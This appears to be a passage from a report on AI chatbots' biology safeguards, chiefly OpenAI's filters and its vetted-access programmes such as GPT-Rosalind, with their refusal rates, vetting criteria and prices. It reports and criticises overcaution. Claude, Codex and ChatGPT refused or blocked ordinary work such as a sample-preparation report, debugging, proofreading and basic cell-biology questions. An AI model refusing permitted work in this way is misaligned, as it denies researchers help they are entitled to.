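In April 2026 TIME reported that many chatbots refuse to say which mutations make the COVID-19 virus easier to transmit. These refusals hardly matter to most users but are a problem for researchers. According to the Bulgarian version of the report on Vesti.bg, James Diggans, vice president of policy and biosecurity at Twist Bioscience, which makes DNA to order for biologists, called the restrictions frustrating but the right decision. He was speaking about chatbots in general and gave no example of OpenAI blocking his own work.

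A more detailed account concerns Anthropic's models. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), a researcher describes a test with Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist at the University of Birmingham. Quick asked for a report on a technique for preparing patient samples for genetic analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but the older Claude Opus 5 and four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, answered. Quick scored the best reports, from two of the open-weight models, at 85% and Claude Opus 5's report at 75%.

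The test did not include an OpenAI model, so it can't show how GPT-5.6 or Astra would have responded. It is still useful because a named expert wrote the question and graded the answers, which is rare in complaints about over-refusal. It also suggests that a scientist refused by one company may have a good alternative at another. The researcher also found Claude inconsistent. In the same week, one release declined to explain a basic genetics term but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses.

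### Blocked work in users' posts

Posts on OpenAI's community forum give the most detail about everyday work. They are good evidence that OpenAI's safeguards blocked certain kinds of task for some people, because users in separate threads quote nearly the same warning. They can't show how often this happens, since people who get answers seldom post. Nobody has checked who the posters are, and most don't give the full request that was blocked.

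**Laboratory protocols.** The user who started the 2026 thread *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'* recalled reporting a similar problem about a year earlier, when OpenAI's systems blocked legitimate protocols over supposedly "actionable steps". That would have been around GPT-5's release in August 2025. The post is a recollection and doesn't name the model or the protocols, so it is weak evidence about GPT-5. The blocks may have been deliberate, since OpenAI's policy is to withhold step-by-step instructions on dual-use subjects.

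The same user had left Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, working overnight on a research task before a deadline in August 2026. Codex stopped and displayed a warning that ended "Eligible researchers can apply for Trusted Access." When the user asked for whatever part of the answer was allowed, Codex displayed the warning again. Safe completion should have produced a partial answer here. The fixed warning suggests that a filter blocked the output, in which case training the model to be as helpful as possible would have had no effect.

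**Code and literature.** csernab wrote in *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?* (July 2026) that ChatGPT and Codex often showed the warning during ordinary work such as debugging code, searching for papers, summarising results and discussing analyses. csernab said the problem had grown in the previous few weeks, especially since GPT-5.6. The complaint about code is easier to believe because GPT-5.5 refused nearly all of the programming tasks in RefusalBench. The timing is plausible too, since OpenAI added new filters with GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 Sol refused far fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's tests, but those tests left out the filters.

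**Proofreading.** Another user wanted ChatGPT only to tidy a finished manuscript and check its spelling, but kept getting the warning. The post doesn't say what the manuscript was about. A filter that looks for risky detail could find as much in a corrected manuscript as in a new answer. But if the user wrote the text, they already knew what it contained, so blocking the corrections didn't keep that information from them.

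One poster said OpenAI's system blocked an answer about whether the acidity inside cells changes while an enterovirus, a common type of virus, replicates in them. The poster blamed the words "virus" and "replication", and Wintermute and colleagues suspected something similar about filters in general. OpenAI's second filter is supposed to read the whole answer, so those words alone shouldn't be enough to block it. OpenAI's own categories would probably treat an explanation of how infected cells behave as low-risk, so if the poster's report is accurate, the block looks like a mistake even by OpenAI's standards.

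**Delays.** A diabetes researcher complained that Astra paused for "a little extra thought" at every turn of a conversation and occasionally censored harmless requests. The researcher blamed a slow second classifier and planned to go back to Claude. The explanation is plausible, since OpenAI does send biology content for a second check. None of the three benchmarks penalizes delayed answers. Claude may not be an improvement, since its models refused a lot of harmless work in those benchmarks.

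An immunology doctoral student in the United States, whose department sponsors their personal OpenAI account, said the restrictions limited half of their work. No other post comes as close to estimating the overall loss, but this is one person's impression, and immunology is one of the fields OpenAI named as dual-use in June 2025. The student also thought GPT Pro understood instructions better than rival models.

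### How OpenAI has responded

Two people replied to csernab. One, who said they were not an OpenAI employee, linked to the application form for Trusted Access for Biology Research. The other, who signed as Smith and didn't mention a role, recommended the same programme. Neither asked which requests had failed. The warning message also directs users to trusted access, but several posters said they couldn't use it because they worked from personal accounts.

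OpenAI has reduced some refusals for everyone. In the company's own tests, its newer models refused far fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.4 did, though Astra was stricter than GPT-5.6 Sol when SecureBio tested both with their safeguards on. OpenAI also offers GPT-Rosalind to organisations, and eligible ones will get each new Rosalind model as it comes out, according to an update in *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). A laboratory whose institution qualifies may now get the protocols and code that ChatGPT withholds, while a scientist with only a personal account is still subject to the ordinary filters.

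## What each access programme opens up

A scientist whose institution passes OpenAI's checks may get fuller answers from a public model, or access to a non-public model with better biology skills. The Life Science Research Special Access Program and Trusted Access for Biology Research offer fuller answers. GPT-Rosalind started in April 2026 as a separate model with better biology skills, but its newest version is the public GPT-6 Astra with looser limits on what it will answer.

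### Life Science Research Special Access Program (2025)

On its help page for this programme, OpenAI repeats its offer of more detailed dual-use answers for approved institutions and says it still blocks content associated with weaponization "or other acute risks". The page doesn't define those risks, name the models, give a price or identify any admitted institution.

It isn't clear how far the programme got. In mid-2026, about a year after OpenAI first promised it, the help page still began "We are building a trusted access program". But the page also described what happens when OpenAI grants access, so some institutions may already have had it.

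Both the model's training and the filters limit what ordinary users see, so OpenAI may have to change both to give approved institutions fuller answers. With only the filters switched off, the model would still often give general answers on dual-use subjects, and if OpenAI changed only the model, the filters could still block the extra detail. OpenAI doesn't say which of the two it changes.

### GPT-Rosalind (April 2026)

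On 16 April 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model designed for long research tasks that involve searching papers and databases, interpreting genetic sequences, planning experiments and analysing data. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches AI model GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, OpenAI built it on its newest internal models.

At first only approved Enterprise customers in the United States could use GPT-Rosalind, through ChatGPT, Codex or the API. The early users OpenAI named were the drug makers Amgen and Moderna, the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific and the Allen Institute, a research organisation. OpenAI was also exploring protein and catalyst design with Los Alamos National Laboratory, and it brought in the consultancies McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group and Bain to help customers put the model to use.

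On the same day, OpenAI released a free plugin for Codex that connects its models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools. Anyone can use the plugin with a mainline model, but only approved organisations can use it with GPT-Rosalind. A biologist without vetted access therefore gets the same connections to data, but with a less specialised model and the ordinary limits.

According to Vesti.bg's *Твърде опасен за хората?*, a spokesperson told TIME that trusted access lets OpenAI give vetted users more capable systems sooner while managing the risk. That explanation fits the April model, GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI presented as better at biology than its public models. OpenAI did not say in its launch announcement whether the model also refused fewer requests.

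**GPT-Rosalind-5.5.** According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (3 June 2026), the company trained GPT-5.5 further on life-science data and trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. OpenAI also left out the automated monitors that block risky answers in real time on its widely available models. The model still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon, and OpenAI checks for misuse after granting access.

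For a researcher who keeps running into the filters, removal of the real-time block may matter more than the extra training. But if the model wrongly gives dangerous help, no automated monitor will stop the answer before the user reads it.

**Worldwide access.** Organisations outside the United States may have had access to GPT-Rosalind before OpenAI's September announcement. Tech Times' *GPT-Rosalind Drug Discovery Update* (2026), published on 4 June, already reported global access and named the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk as a new partner. The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI admitted some foreign organisations during the research preview, which ended in September, and opened applications more widely afterwards.

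**GPT-Rosalind-6.** The October 2026 version gives approved organisations Astra with different limits instead of the separately trained model they got before. Infobae reported that OpenAI offers it in the Work and Codex parts of ChatGPT but not in the ordinary chat tab, and that API access requires separate approval. Eligibility is the same as for version 5.5.

The difference in limits shows up in a multiple-choice test of knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to creating biological threats, which OpenAI developed with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4%. When OpenAI took each model's most frequent answer over 32 attempts and gave no credit for refusals, Astra got 63.3% right and GPT-Rosalind-6 got 78.3%. Because the two models have the same weights, most of that 15-point gap probably comes from questions Astra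 could have answered but refused.

GPT-Rosalind-5.5 refused only 1.8% of the same questions. An organisation that moves to the new version therefore gets a stronger model that may refuse more of its requests. The test deliberately uses sensitive questions, so it doesn't show how often either version refuses harmless ones.

### Rosalind Biodefense (May 2026)

OpenAI announced Rosalind Biodefense on 29 May 2026 for people who build tools to prevent, detect or respond to outbreaks and biological attacks. According to OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, approved developers get free API access to GPT-Rosalind, rather than a separate model, and help launching what they build. Suitable projects include modelling how a disease spreads, detecting outbreaks early, screening, and public-health measures that don't rely on drugs. OpenAI accepts applications worldwide.

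On the same day, OpenAI offered GPT-Rosalind to selected US government bodies and allied partners with public-health or biodefence missions. Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* that OpenAI had briefed the White House and several federal agencies and was preparing to bring in agencies focused on public health.

The partners OpenAI named at the launch do quite different work:

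- **Fourth Eon Biosecurity** builds software that screens orders for synthetic DNA, so that suppliers can spot unsafe or malicious ones. It planned to test GPT-Rosalind for analysing sequences and writing threat assessments.
- **Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory**, a US government laboratory, combines AI with supercomputing, simulation and laboratory tests to design and evaluate possible medical countermeasures.
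- **The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory** intended to add GPT-Rosalind to a system for engineering proteins, to speed up the screening of altered enzymes for treatments, countermeasures and the study of emerging threats.
- **The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI)**, which works to speed up the development of epidemic vaccines, was to use the model in its 100 Days Mission. That work includes the Ebola outbreak then spreading in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, caused by a strain with no licensed vaccine.

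OpenAI excluded dangerous gain-of-function research more clearly here than in its other programmes. In a footnote to its June 2026 plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, it said approved uses do not include such research, as a US executive order defines it. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, and the dangerous sort could make a disease-causing agent more harmful. Scientists may do it for legitimate reasons, such as preparing for a future pandemic, so a ban only on helping with weaponization would not clearly cover it.

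### Trusted Access for Biology Research (2026)

This programme probably opened in spring or summer 2026, though OpenAI's application page gives no launch date. The page mentions GPT-Rosalind, so its current wording dates from April 2026 or later, and a forum user linked to the application form in reply to csernab's July complaint. OpenAI could have accepted applications earlier under different wording.

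The programme covers OpenAI's mainline models. Under its terms, approved uses include biomedical research, vaccine and diagnostic development, genomics, computational biology, laboratory support, regulatory work and supervised teaching. These uses are broad enough to cover much of the work that users said the safeguards had blocked.

OpenAI invites eligible researchers to apply in the warning it shows blocked users, which implies that approval removes at least some of the blocks. But it doesn't say which ones, or whether it switches off the filters, relaxes them or changes how the model responds to dual-use questions. It also doesn't list the models that approval covers, which matters because it keeps releasing new ones. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reports that OpenAI also classes those two newer mainline models as High in biology.

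Organisations that need OpenAI's "most bio-capable models" should apply for GPT-Rosalind instead, according to the application page. The distinction was clearer when Rosalind was trained separately. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-Rosalind-6 now have the same weights, and OpenAI hasn't explained how the limits on answers differ between approved organisations using each model.

### Permissions and prices compared

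OpenAI charges by the token, a small unit of text that a model reads or writes. The table lists API or ChatGPT prices per million tokens of input and output.

| Service | Model | Intended user | What changes | What stays blocked | Price: input / output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary access | Mainline models, such as GPT-6 Astra | Anyone | Nothing | Weaponization assistance and detailed high-risk dual-use help | $10 / $50 for Astra |
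| Life Science Research Special Access Program | Not named | Select institutions with service agreements | More detailed dual-use answers | Weaponization and "other acute risks" | Not published |
| GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 with extra life-science training | Approved organisations | Better biology skills, fewer refusals, no real-time automated blocking | Malicious requests that would enable weaponization | $5 / $25 |
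| GPT-Rosalind-6 | Same weights as GPT-6 Astra | Approved organisations | Wider limits on answers | Help with making biological weapons | $15 / $75 |
| Rosalind Biodefense | GPT-Rosalind | Vetted developers of defensive tools | Sponsored access and launch support | Weaponization and dangerous gain-of-function research | Free API use |
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Mainline models, not listed | Vetted organisations | Not specified | Not specified, though OpenAI blocks weaponization for everyone | No separate price published |

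The Rosalind prices took effect on 5 October 2026. Before that, using the preview did not consume customers' credits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*. OpenAI sells version 5.5 through the API under two names, Research and Discovery, at the same price. It limits the Research version to approved internal research, so a company presumably can't build it into a product for its own customers.

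OpenAI lists GPT-Rosalind-6 at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, 50% more than the $10 and $50 it charges for Astra in ChatGPT. An analysis that uses two million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens would cost $45 with GPT-Rosalind-6, $30 with Astra and $15 with GPT-Rosalind-5.5. Since the weights are the same, the extra $15 over Astra pays for different limits and whatever service comes with them. These costs could change soon, because OpenAI calls its ChatGPT price for GPT-6 Rosalind Research promotional and commits to it only until 31 December 2026.

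### One harmless request under each service

This invented request illustrates OpenAI's published rules. A technician at a company that makes blood-sugar tests grows a harmless laboratory strain of bacteria to produce an enzyme for the tests. The bacteria yield much less enzyme when she moves them from a small flask to a larger vessel. She gives the model her procedure and asks what probably went wrong and what to change in the next run.

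With ordinary access, the outcome is hard to predict because OpenAI's definition of high-risk dual-use biology doesn't exempt harmless bacteria. If the model and the filters treat her request as routine, she gets a specific diagnosis. If they apply the definition literally, the model may give only a general explanation, such as that larger cultures often get too little oxygen. A filter could also block a detailed answer and show her the warning about trusted access.

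If her company has Trusted Access for Biology Research, she uses the same mainline model. Her work fits two of the approved uses, diagnostic development and laboratory support, so she should be less likely to see the warning. It is unclear from OpenAI's rules whether she would also get more detail from the model.

GPT-Rosalind-5.5 should give her a specific answer, because OpenAI trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and doesn't use automated monitors to block its answers as it generates them. If OpenAI later reviewed the conversation, it could compare her question with the purpose it had approved.

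The change would be greater for the postdoc whose respiratory virus cultures give poor yields. An approved service might help her with her actual procedure instead of answering only in general terms. She might not get better expertise, though, because OpenAI did not specifically train GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on virology, and the model scored below the ordinary GPT-5.5 on a set of virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio.

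### GPT-Rosalind's test results

OpenAI used three sets of results to argue that the first GPT-Rosalind was a more capable model. They show an advantage on some tasks, but a smaller one than OpenAI's summary suggests.

**BixBench** measures how well models handle the kind of bioinformatics and data analysis that working scientists do. OpenAI said GPT-Rosalind had the best performance of any model with a published score. The Decoder reports 0.751 for GPT-Rosalind, about two percentage points above the mainline model GPT-5.4, at 0.732.

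LABBench2 has 11 tasks, including finding papers, querying databases, working with sequences and designing protocols. GPT-Rosalind beat GPT-5.4 on six. Two equally good models that never tied would each have an even chance of winning at least six, so the count alone is weak evidence that GPT-Rosalind is better. The size of the gains matters more. OpenAI reported the largest gain on CloningQA, in which a model must design the DNA and enzymes for a procedure that copies and joins pieces of genetic material.

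**The RNA test** used unpublished sequences from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, so GPT-Rosalind could not have seen the answers in training. RNA is a molecule that cells use to carry and control genetic information. One task was to predict how well given RNA sequences would perform a function, and the other was to write new sequences. OpenAI compared the model's scores with 57 earlier scores by human experts in AI and biology. The model ranked above the 95th percentile for prediction and around the 84th for writing sequences.

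Those rankings count only the best of ten submissions. Suppose someone picked ten expert scores at random. The best of the ten would typically land at about the 93rd percentile:

typical best percentile = 0.5^(1/10) ≈ 0.93

By that standard, the model's prediction result is only slightly better than what ten ordinary expert attempts would produce, and its sequence-writing result is worse. The comparison is probably too harsh on the model, because ten submissions by one model are likely to resemble each other more than the work of ten different experts. OpenAI also didn't say whether the experts had several attempts. The result would be much easier to judge if OpenAI had reported a typical score from a single submission.

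Later versions of GPT-Rosalind did better on OpenAI's tests, and the company compared GPT-Rosalind-5.5 directly with GPT-5.5, the model it was built from. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2% on Labwork Bench, against 55.8% for GPT-5.5. The benchmark uses unpublished data from real laboratory protocols to test whether a model can link a change in procedure to its result. Tech Times also reported that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 used 31% fewer tokens than GPT-5.5 on genomics work. In *OpenAI research and product leads detail GPT-Rosalind capabilities and benchmarks*, Buntz (2026) wrote that GPT-Rosalind beat GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on LifeSciBench, an OpenAI benchmark judged by outside experts. The comparison did not include Anthropic's Claude models.

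OpenAI compared GPT-Rosalind-6 with version 5.5 on three tests. Scores rose from 28.9% to 49.6% in medicinal chemistry, from 16.7% to 37.7% in genomic data analysis, and from 44.0% to 61.3% on tasks contributed by working scientists. Infobae noted that OpenAI used the largest reasoning budget it had tested, and that the genomics set-up differed from the one customers get. Since GPT-Rosalind-6 had no extra training, these gains mostly reflect Astra's progress over GPT-5.5. Comparing GPT-Rosalind-6 with Astra would better show what an organisation gains from approval.

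### What OpenAI has not published

OpenAI has not said how many organisations have applied to any of these programmes, or how many it has admitted or turned down. It has named customers and partners for GPT-Rosalind and Rosalind Biodefense, but none for the Special Access Program or Trusted Access for Biology Research.

In their launch statements, the partners described plans and reported no discoveries or time savings. Fourth Eon was "excited to test" the model, Lawrence Livermore was examining how it could help, and OpenAI quoted Amgen's head of AI and data on the "potential to accelerate" the delivery of medicines.

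OpenAI also hasn't published refusal rates for the same organisation before and after approval. The closest figures are for GPT-Rosalind-6 and Astra, but they cover only one set of sensitive multiple-choice questions. OpenAI has published no figure for Trusted Access for Biology Research, the programme that most blocked researchers would probably apply to. An approved organisation could produce one by running RefusalBench's prompts about ordinary human proteins and comparing the result with GPT-5.5's refusal rate without vetted access.

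## How OpenAI vets applicants

OpenAI approves organisations for vetted access, so a virologist can't get it just by proving that she is one. Someone with authority to represent her institute has to apply, and the institute has to take responsibility for how its staff use the model. OpenAI can check documents to confirm that the institute and the applicant are real. For much of the rest, such as how well the institute supervises its staff, it seems to rely on the applicant's answers and on a contract that makes false answers a breach.

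### Where an application starts

In 2025, an institution that wanted to join the Life Science Research Special Access Program had to ask its OpenAI account representative for an application. OpenAI later put its application forms online.

Applicants to Trusted Access for Biology Research name a main contact and give their organisation's OpenAI ID number. An organisation without an ID can enter "N/A", so it doesn't have to be a customer already. If an organisation has no signed contract with OpenAI, OpenAI's standard services agreement applies. OpenAI warns that incomplete or misleading answers may delay or prevent approval.

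OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a longer process for GPT-Rosalind. Organisations with an Enterprise or Business agreement can apply. The applicant signs in with the organisation's account, completes a verification step, describes the research and intended use, and reviews the options for handling data.

If a laboratory is at a US university without an Enterprise agreement, its principal investigator or another designated lead applies through the Rosalind Academic Plan. If the university has an agreement, the laboratory goes through the university's administrators or its OpenAI account team. Approval of one laboratory doesn't cover others at the same university, even if they share an email domain.

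Applying to Rosalind Biodefense, which sponsors free use of GPT-Rosalind, is more like applying for a research grant. Applicants explain who will do the work, when and where it will happen, what would count as success and how they will share the results. OpenAI also asks for a budget that shows what the team could achieve with different levels of funding.

### Identity and authority

Applicants to Trusted Access for Biology Research must be able to prove their identity, their affiliation, and their authority to apply on behalf of their organisation. OpenAI doesn't list the documents it accepts as proof.

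According to *Request access*, OpenAI's form for the GPT-Rosalind research preview, applicants had to pass a government ID check and provide basic business information after submitting their answers. OpenAI's newer instructions still require verification and tell applicants not to send identity documents in ordinary support messages, which suggests that OpenAI still collects them.

An ID check links the application to a real person, whom OpenAI can ban or report if something goes wrong. It doesn't show that the person works where they say they do or has good intentions. For applicants outside government, OpenAI therefore adds business verification and "compliance-screening checks", which it says help to keep out fraudulent applicants and those it can't reliably trace. OpenAI doesn't explain what the screening involves, though it presumably includes checking sanctions lists.

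The applicant's authority is harder to establish. The person who submits the form for Trusted Access for Biology Research declares that they are authorised to sign for the organisation and have obtained all the internal approvals they need. OpenAI relies on this declaration unless it asks for more documents.

For GPT-Rosalind, a verified owner or administrator of the organisation's account must also accept the terms, acknowledge the price and authorise activation. This should stop a researcher from signing up a university without its knowledge. But OpenAI doesn't say that the applicant and the person who authorises activation must be different people, so one person at a small company might be able to complete both steps.

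### A research purpose that fits the institution

Trusted Access for Biology Research requires that the research fit the institution's mission. The postdoc's institute would easily meet this rule because growing a respiratory virus is an ordinary part of vaccine development. A company that sells accounting software would have trouble justifying a request for the same help.

This criterion works best against applicants with no plausible connection to biology. It is much less effective at detecting a harmful project at a legitimate institution, since someone planning misuse at a vaccine laboratory could describe a purpose that fits the laboratory's mission.

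Applicants for GPT-Rosalind must show that they do legitimate research with "clear public benefit". OpenAI's examples are advancing biomedical science, improving public health and strengthening biodefence. Commercial work can qualify, since Amgen and Moderna were among the first customers. OpenAI has not said how it would treat a project whose public benefit is less obvious, such as a study meant only to help an investor value a biotechnology company. Such "life-sciences diligence" is, by contrast, an approved use under the terms of Trusted Access for Biology Research.

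Rosalind Biodefense has the most demanding test of purpose. Applicants must explain why AI would be useful for their work, and OpenAI expects them to license or distribute the results for maximum public benefit. A company that wants to keep its findings secret may therefore be better off applying for paid access.

### The review

A member of OpenAI's team reviews the application. For GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI said it considers whether the applicant has:

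- a legitimate life-science or related mission
- a credible use for the model
- appropriate governance of its research and operations
- the ability to control who uses the model

According to Infobae, the same criteria apply to GPT-Rosalind-6. Government bodies have a separate route, limited to approved work on biosecurity, public-health preparedness and biodefence.

OpenAI described trusted access and controlled deployment as the "primary safeguard" for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which runs without the real-time filters, so admitting the wrong organisation is a more serious mistake than misjudging one user of ordinary ChatGPT.

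The review also determines how much access an organisation gets. OpenAI now divides GPT-Rosalind into two tiers, Discovery and Research. Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing papers and analysing data, and comes with stricter monitoring. Research is for more advanced biology and includes the newest model. An organisation approved for Discovery needs another review to move to Research.

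OpenAI has not said who the reviewers are, whether any of them are biologists, or how long a decision takes. It mentions specialists only in connection with suspicious activity after access begins, and only "where available". Rejected applicants to Rosalind Biodefense get no detailed feedback, but they can revise their proposal and reapply. OpenAI tells GPT-Rosalind applicants with questions about a decision to follow the instructions in their decision notice, and says that reapplying does not guarantee approval.

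### Who chooses the users

An approved organisation chooses which of its people can use the model. In an Enterprise workspace, an administrator invites people by email or uploads a list, and the owner gives the approved users a role that includes GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI advises leaving the model off for everyone else. It also warns that if a person has several roles, one can grant access even when another denies it.

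OpenAI's set-up instructions don't mention an ID check for each user. The organisation decides which of its staff have a legitimate need, and OpenAI requires it to give them no more access than their work calls for. For example, WashU IT, the technology department at Washington University in St. Louis, announced that it would give the university's research community access through a dedicated workspace, with instructions on responsible use. It didn't explain how it would select the researchers.

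This arrangement makes some sense because the university knows its staff far better than OpenAI does, but it also makes the quality of the vetting depend on the institution. A university that checks each researcher's project and one that approves anyone who asks could both meet OpenAI's published criteria on paper.

### What the contract requires

The terms of Trusted Access for Biology Research become part of the customer's agreement with OpenAI. They impose several duties:

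- **Accurate information.** The organisation must report any material change to the answers in its application. A false answer, or a failure to report a change, is a material breach of the whole agreement.
- **Approved uses only.** The customer may use the service solely for the research described in its approved application. If the postdoc's institute applied for vaccine work and later started a different kind of project, it would need to tell OpenAI.
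- **Misconduct reporting.** The organisation needs policies on misconduct and a way to report it, such as an anonymous channel for whistleblowers.
- **Insider-risk controls.** These guard against people who have permission to use a system and abuse it. OpenAI's examples are regular reviews of who has access, splitting sensitive duties between people, and background checks "where appropriate".
- **A named person responsible.** This person leads the monitoring of insider threats and oversees use of the programme.
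- **Notice within 24 hours.** The customer must tell OpenAI about any suspected or actual unauthorised access, misuse or breach of the terms. A shared password would probably count, even if nobody asked a dangerous question.

In the section on internal controls, OpenAI asks the customer to tick all the statements "that apply". It isn't clear whether OpenAI would turn down an organisation that lacked one of the controls.

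The customer also agrees to indemnify OpenAI, which means covering its losses. If someone used the institute's approved login in breach of the terms and an injured person sued OpenAI, the institute would have to pay OpenAI's damages and reasonable legal fees. Government bodies that cannot legally make such a promise are exempt, which may help some state universities.

OpenAI keeps much more freedom for itself. At its "sole discretion" it can suspend or end access without a refund, demand more documents or add new conditions. It can also change the terms by posting a new version online, and a customer that keeps using the service accepts the changes. The programme's terms don't provide for an appeal. These terms let OpenAI act quickly in an emergency, but a laboratory that builds a two-year project around the service has little protection if OpenAI makes a mistake.

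GPT-Rosalind customers must also train new users, manage logins securely and remove people who no longer need access. They may not share credentials or offer the model to outsiders through their own products. Infobae reported that GPT-Rosalind-6 customers must have a qualified person review the model's results before using them in experiments, publications or important decisions.

### The criteria compared

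| Programme | Who applies | Identity checks | Purpose | Governance and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life Science Research Special Access Program | Select institutions with service agreements | Not published | OpenAI considers the intended use | "Governance and safety indicators", including biosafety and security controls |
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Authorised person at an organisation | Identity, affiliation and authority | Must fit the institution's mission | Misconduct channels, insider-risk controls, named lead, 24-hour notice |
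| GPT-Rosalind | Authorised member of an Enterprise or Business customer | Verification of applicant and organisation; government ID check during the preview | Legitimate research with clear public benefit | Misconduct and compliance processes, insider-risk controls, accountable person, restricted access |
| Rosalind Academic Plan | Principal investigator or lead of a US university laboratory | Separate verification | Academic life-science research | Laboratory lead controls access |
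| Government route to GPT-Rosalind | Selected US government bodies and allied partners | Separate route | Approved biosecurity, public-health or biodefence work | Governance review and restricted access |
| Rosalind Biodefense | Qualified teams worldwide | Contact details and OpenAI ID | Defensive project with a plan to share results | Written answers on biosecurity, access controls and team readiness |

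### Biosafety and particular experiments

In its brief 2025 wording, OpenAI listed biosafety controls, the practices that prevent accidental infections and releases, among its "governance and safety indicators." It did not say what the controls had to include or how it would check them.

By 2026 OpenAI had replaced the general term "governance" with things an organisation either has or lacks, such as a reporting channel and a named responsible person. This is an improvement because applicants can prepare for the review and OpenAI can hold them to specific promises. Words such as "strong", "credible" and "legitimate" still leave most of the judgement to the reviewer.

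The new detail is mostly about staff and accounts. OpenAI's three principles for GPT-Rosalind are beneficial use, strong governance and safety oversight, and controlled access with secure systems. Its examples for the second are misconduct reporting, insider-risk controls and a person accountable for safety. A university's personnel and technology departments could provide most of the evidence for these principles without describing how its laboratories handle viruses. In the terms of Trusted Access for Biology Research, OpenAI mentions biosafety only as a subject that customers may research.

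OpenAI may still ask about laboratory safety during a review, since applicants must be willing to provide more documents. The closest thing to a standard question on the subject is in the Rosalind Biodefense form, which has a section called "Responsible Use & Biosecurity" with two answers of up to 2,500 characters (roughly 400 words) each. Biosecurity means preventing theft and deliberate misuse, so this section may not cover accidents.

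OpenAI also does not describe any approval of individual experiments. It approves a purpose, which can cover many experiments. If the postdoc's institute has approval for respiratory vaccine research, she could ask about her failing cultures one day and about altering the virus the next. The second question could carry much more risk, but OpenAI would not have reviewed either in advance. It would rely on the model to refuse a clearly malicious request and on later monitoring to detect problems.

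The human review required for GPT-Rosalind-6 applies to particular experiments, but the customer carries it out. It should help catch scientific errors and unsafe suggestions, but it is less useful if the reviewers are the ones misusing the model.

Many US research institutions have biosafety committees that review certain genetic-engineering experiments before they begin. OpenAI doesn't list a committee's approval letter as a requirement, but it could ask for one when a project needs committee approval. This would add little work for the applicant.

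### The US Federal Select Agent Program

The Federal Select Agent Program is an example of stricter vetting. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the program, which regulates who may possess, use or transfer certain dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins, known as select agents. The comparison here uses the rules for agents that threaten human health (42 CFR Part 73).

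A laboratory must register before it can hold a select agent. It names a responsible official, who must be present at the site, and writes plans for security, biosafety and emergencies. Regulators can inspect the laboratory before registering it and can return without warning. Everyone who will have access to the agent needs government approval after a security risk assessment, in which the FBI looks for disqualifying facts such as serious criminal convictions. For the most dangerous agents, the laboratory must also assess each person's suitability and keep monitoring it.

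| | Federal Select Agent Program | OpenAI's programmes |
|---|---|---|
| What it controls | Possession, use and transfer of listed agents | Use of AI models for biology |
| Individual users | Government approval for each person with access | Organisation chooses its users |
| Laboratory safety | Written biosafety plan and official inspections | No published inspection requirement |
| Particular experiments | Prior approval for some high-risk types | Approval of a general purpose |
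| Reporting problems | Immediately after discovering a theft, loss or release, with a written report within seven days | Within 24 hours under Trusted Access for Biology Research |
| Length of approval | Three years at most | No fixed period published |
| Challenging a refusal | Written appeal | No published appeal process |

The two systems differ most in whom they check. The government assesses everyone at an institute who works with a select agent, whereas for GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI may check only the applicant and the account owner and rely on the institute to vouch for the other users.

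OpenAI would gain little by copying the government's whole select agent programme. A select agent can infect people if it escapes, whereas someone still has to turn a model's information into a physical agent. Many GPT-Rosalind users work only with data and have no laboratory to inspect. Teams that grow harmless bacteria or study the many respiratory viruses not on the government's list also don't have to register with the programme, but they may still need vetted access to get detailed answers from OpenAI.

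The government's security assessment can exclude people with a disqualifying record, but it can't reveal a person's intentions either, and someone with no record may still want to do harm. Its advantage over OpenAI's approach is that an independent body checks every user against the same standard and the laboratory has to show inspectors what it does.

Registration could still be useful evidence for OpenAI, because a registered laboratory has already passed checks on its people and premises that would be expensive for a software company to repeat. OpenAI doesn't mention registration in its published criteria, and requiring it would exclude most biologists.

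### NTI's questions from 2025

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published a largely favourable assessment of its safeguards. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran praised OpenAI for treating the model as High without definitive evidence of danger, but asked what vetting would let trusted access serve qualified researchers without weakening security.

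OpenAI has partly answered Teran's question about vetting. In 2025 it had published little more than a list of things it would consider, but applicants can now read the main criteria, the steps and, for Trusted Access for Biology Research, the contract terms. Teran also asked about the result, and published criteria can't show whether qualified researchers get in or unsuitable ones stay out. Showing that would take figures on approvals, refusals and waiting times, along with an outside check on a sample of decisions, and OpenAI has published neither.

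GPT-Rosalind's two tiers partly address the question about balance. A laboratory that mainly analyses data can get Discovery access under closer monitoring, while OpenAI reserves its most capable biology service for organisations that pass a further review. Whether this works for researchers depends on how many can apply, since every route requires an organisation to back them.

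## Researchers the programmes leave out

Every route to looser biology limits requires an organisation's backing, so a scientist who pays for her own account can't apply, however well qualified she is. Under OpenAI's published rules, only one route now excludes people for living outside the United States, though some users think their location shuts them out too.

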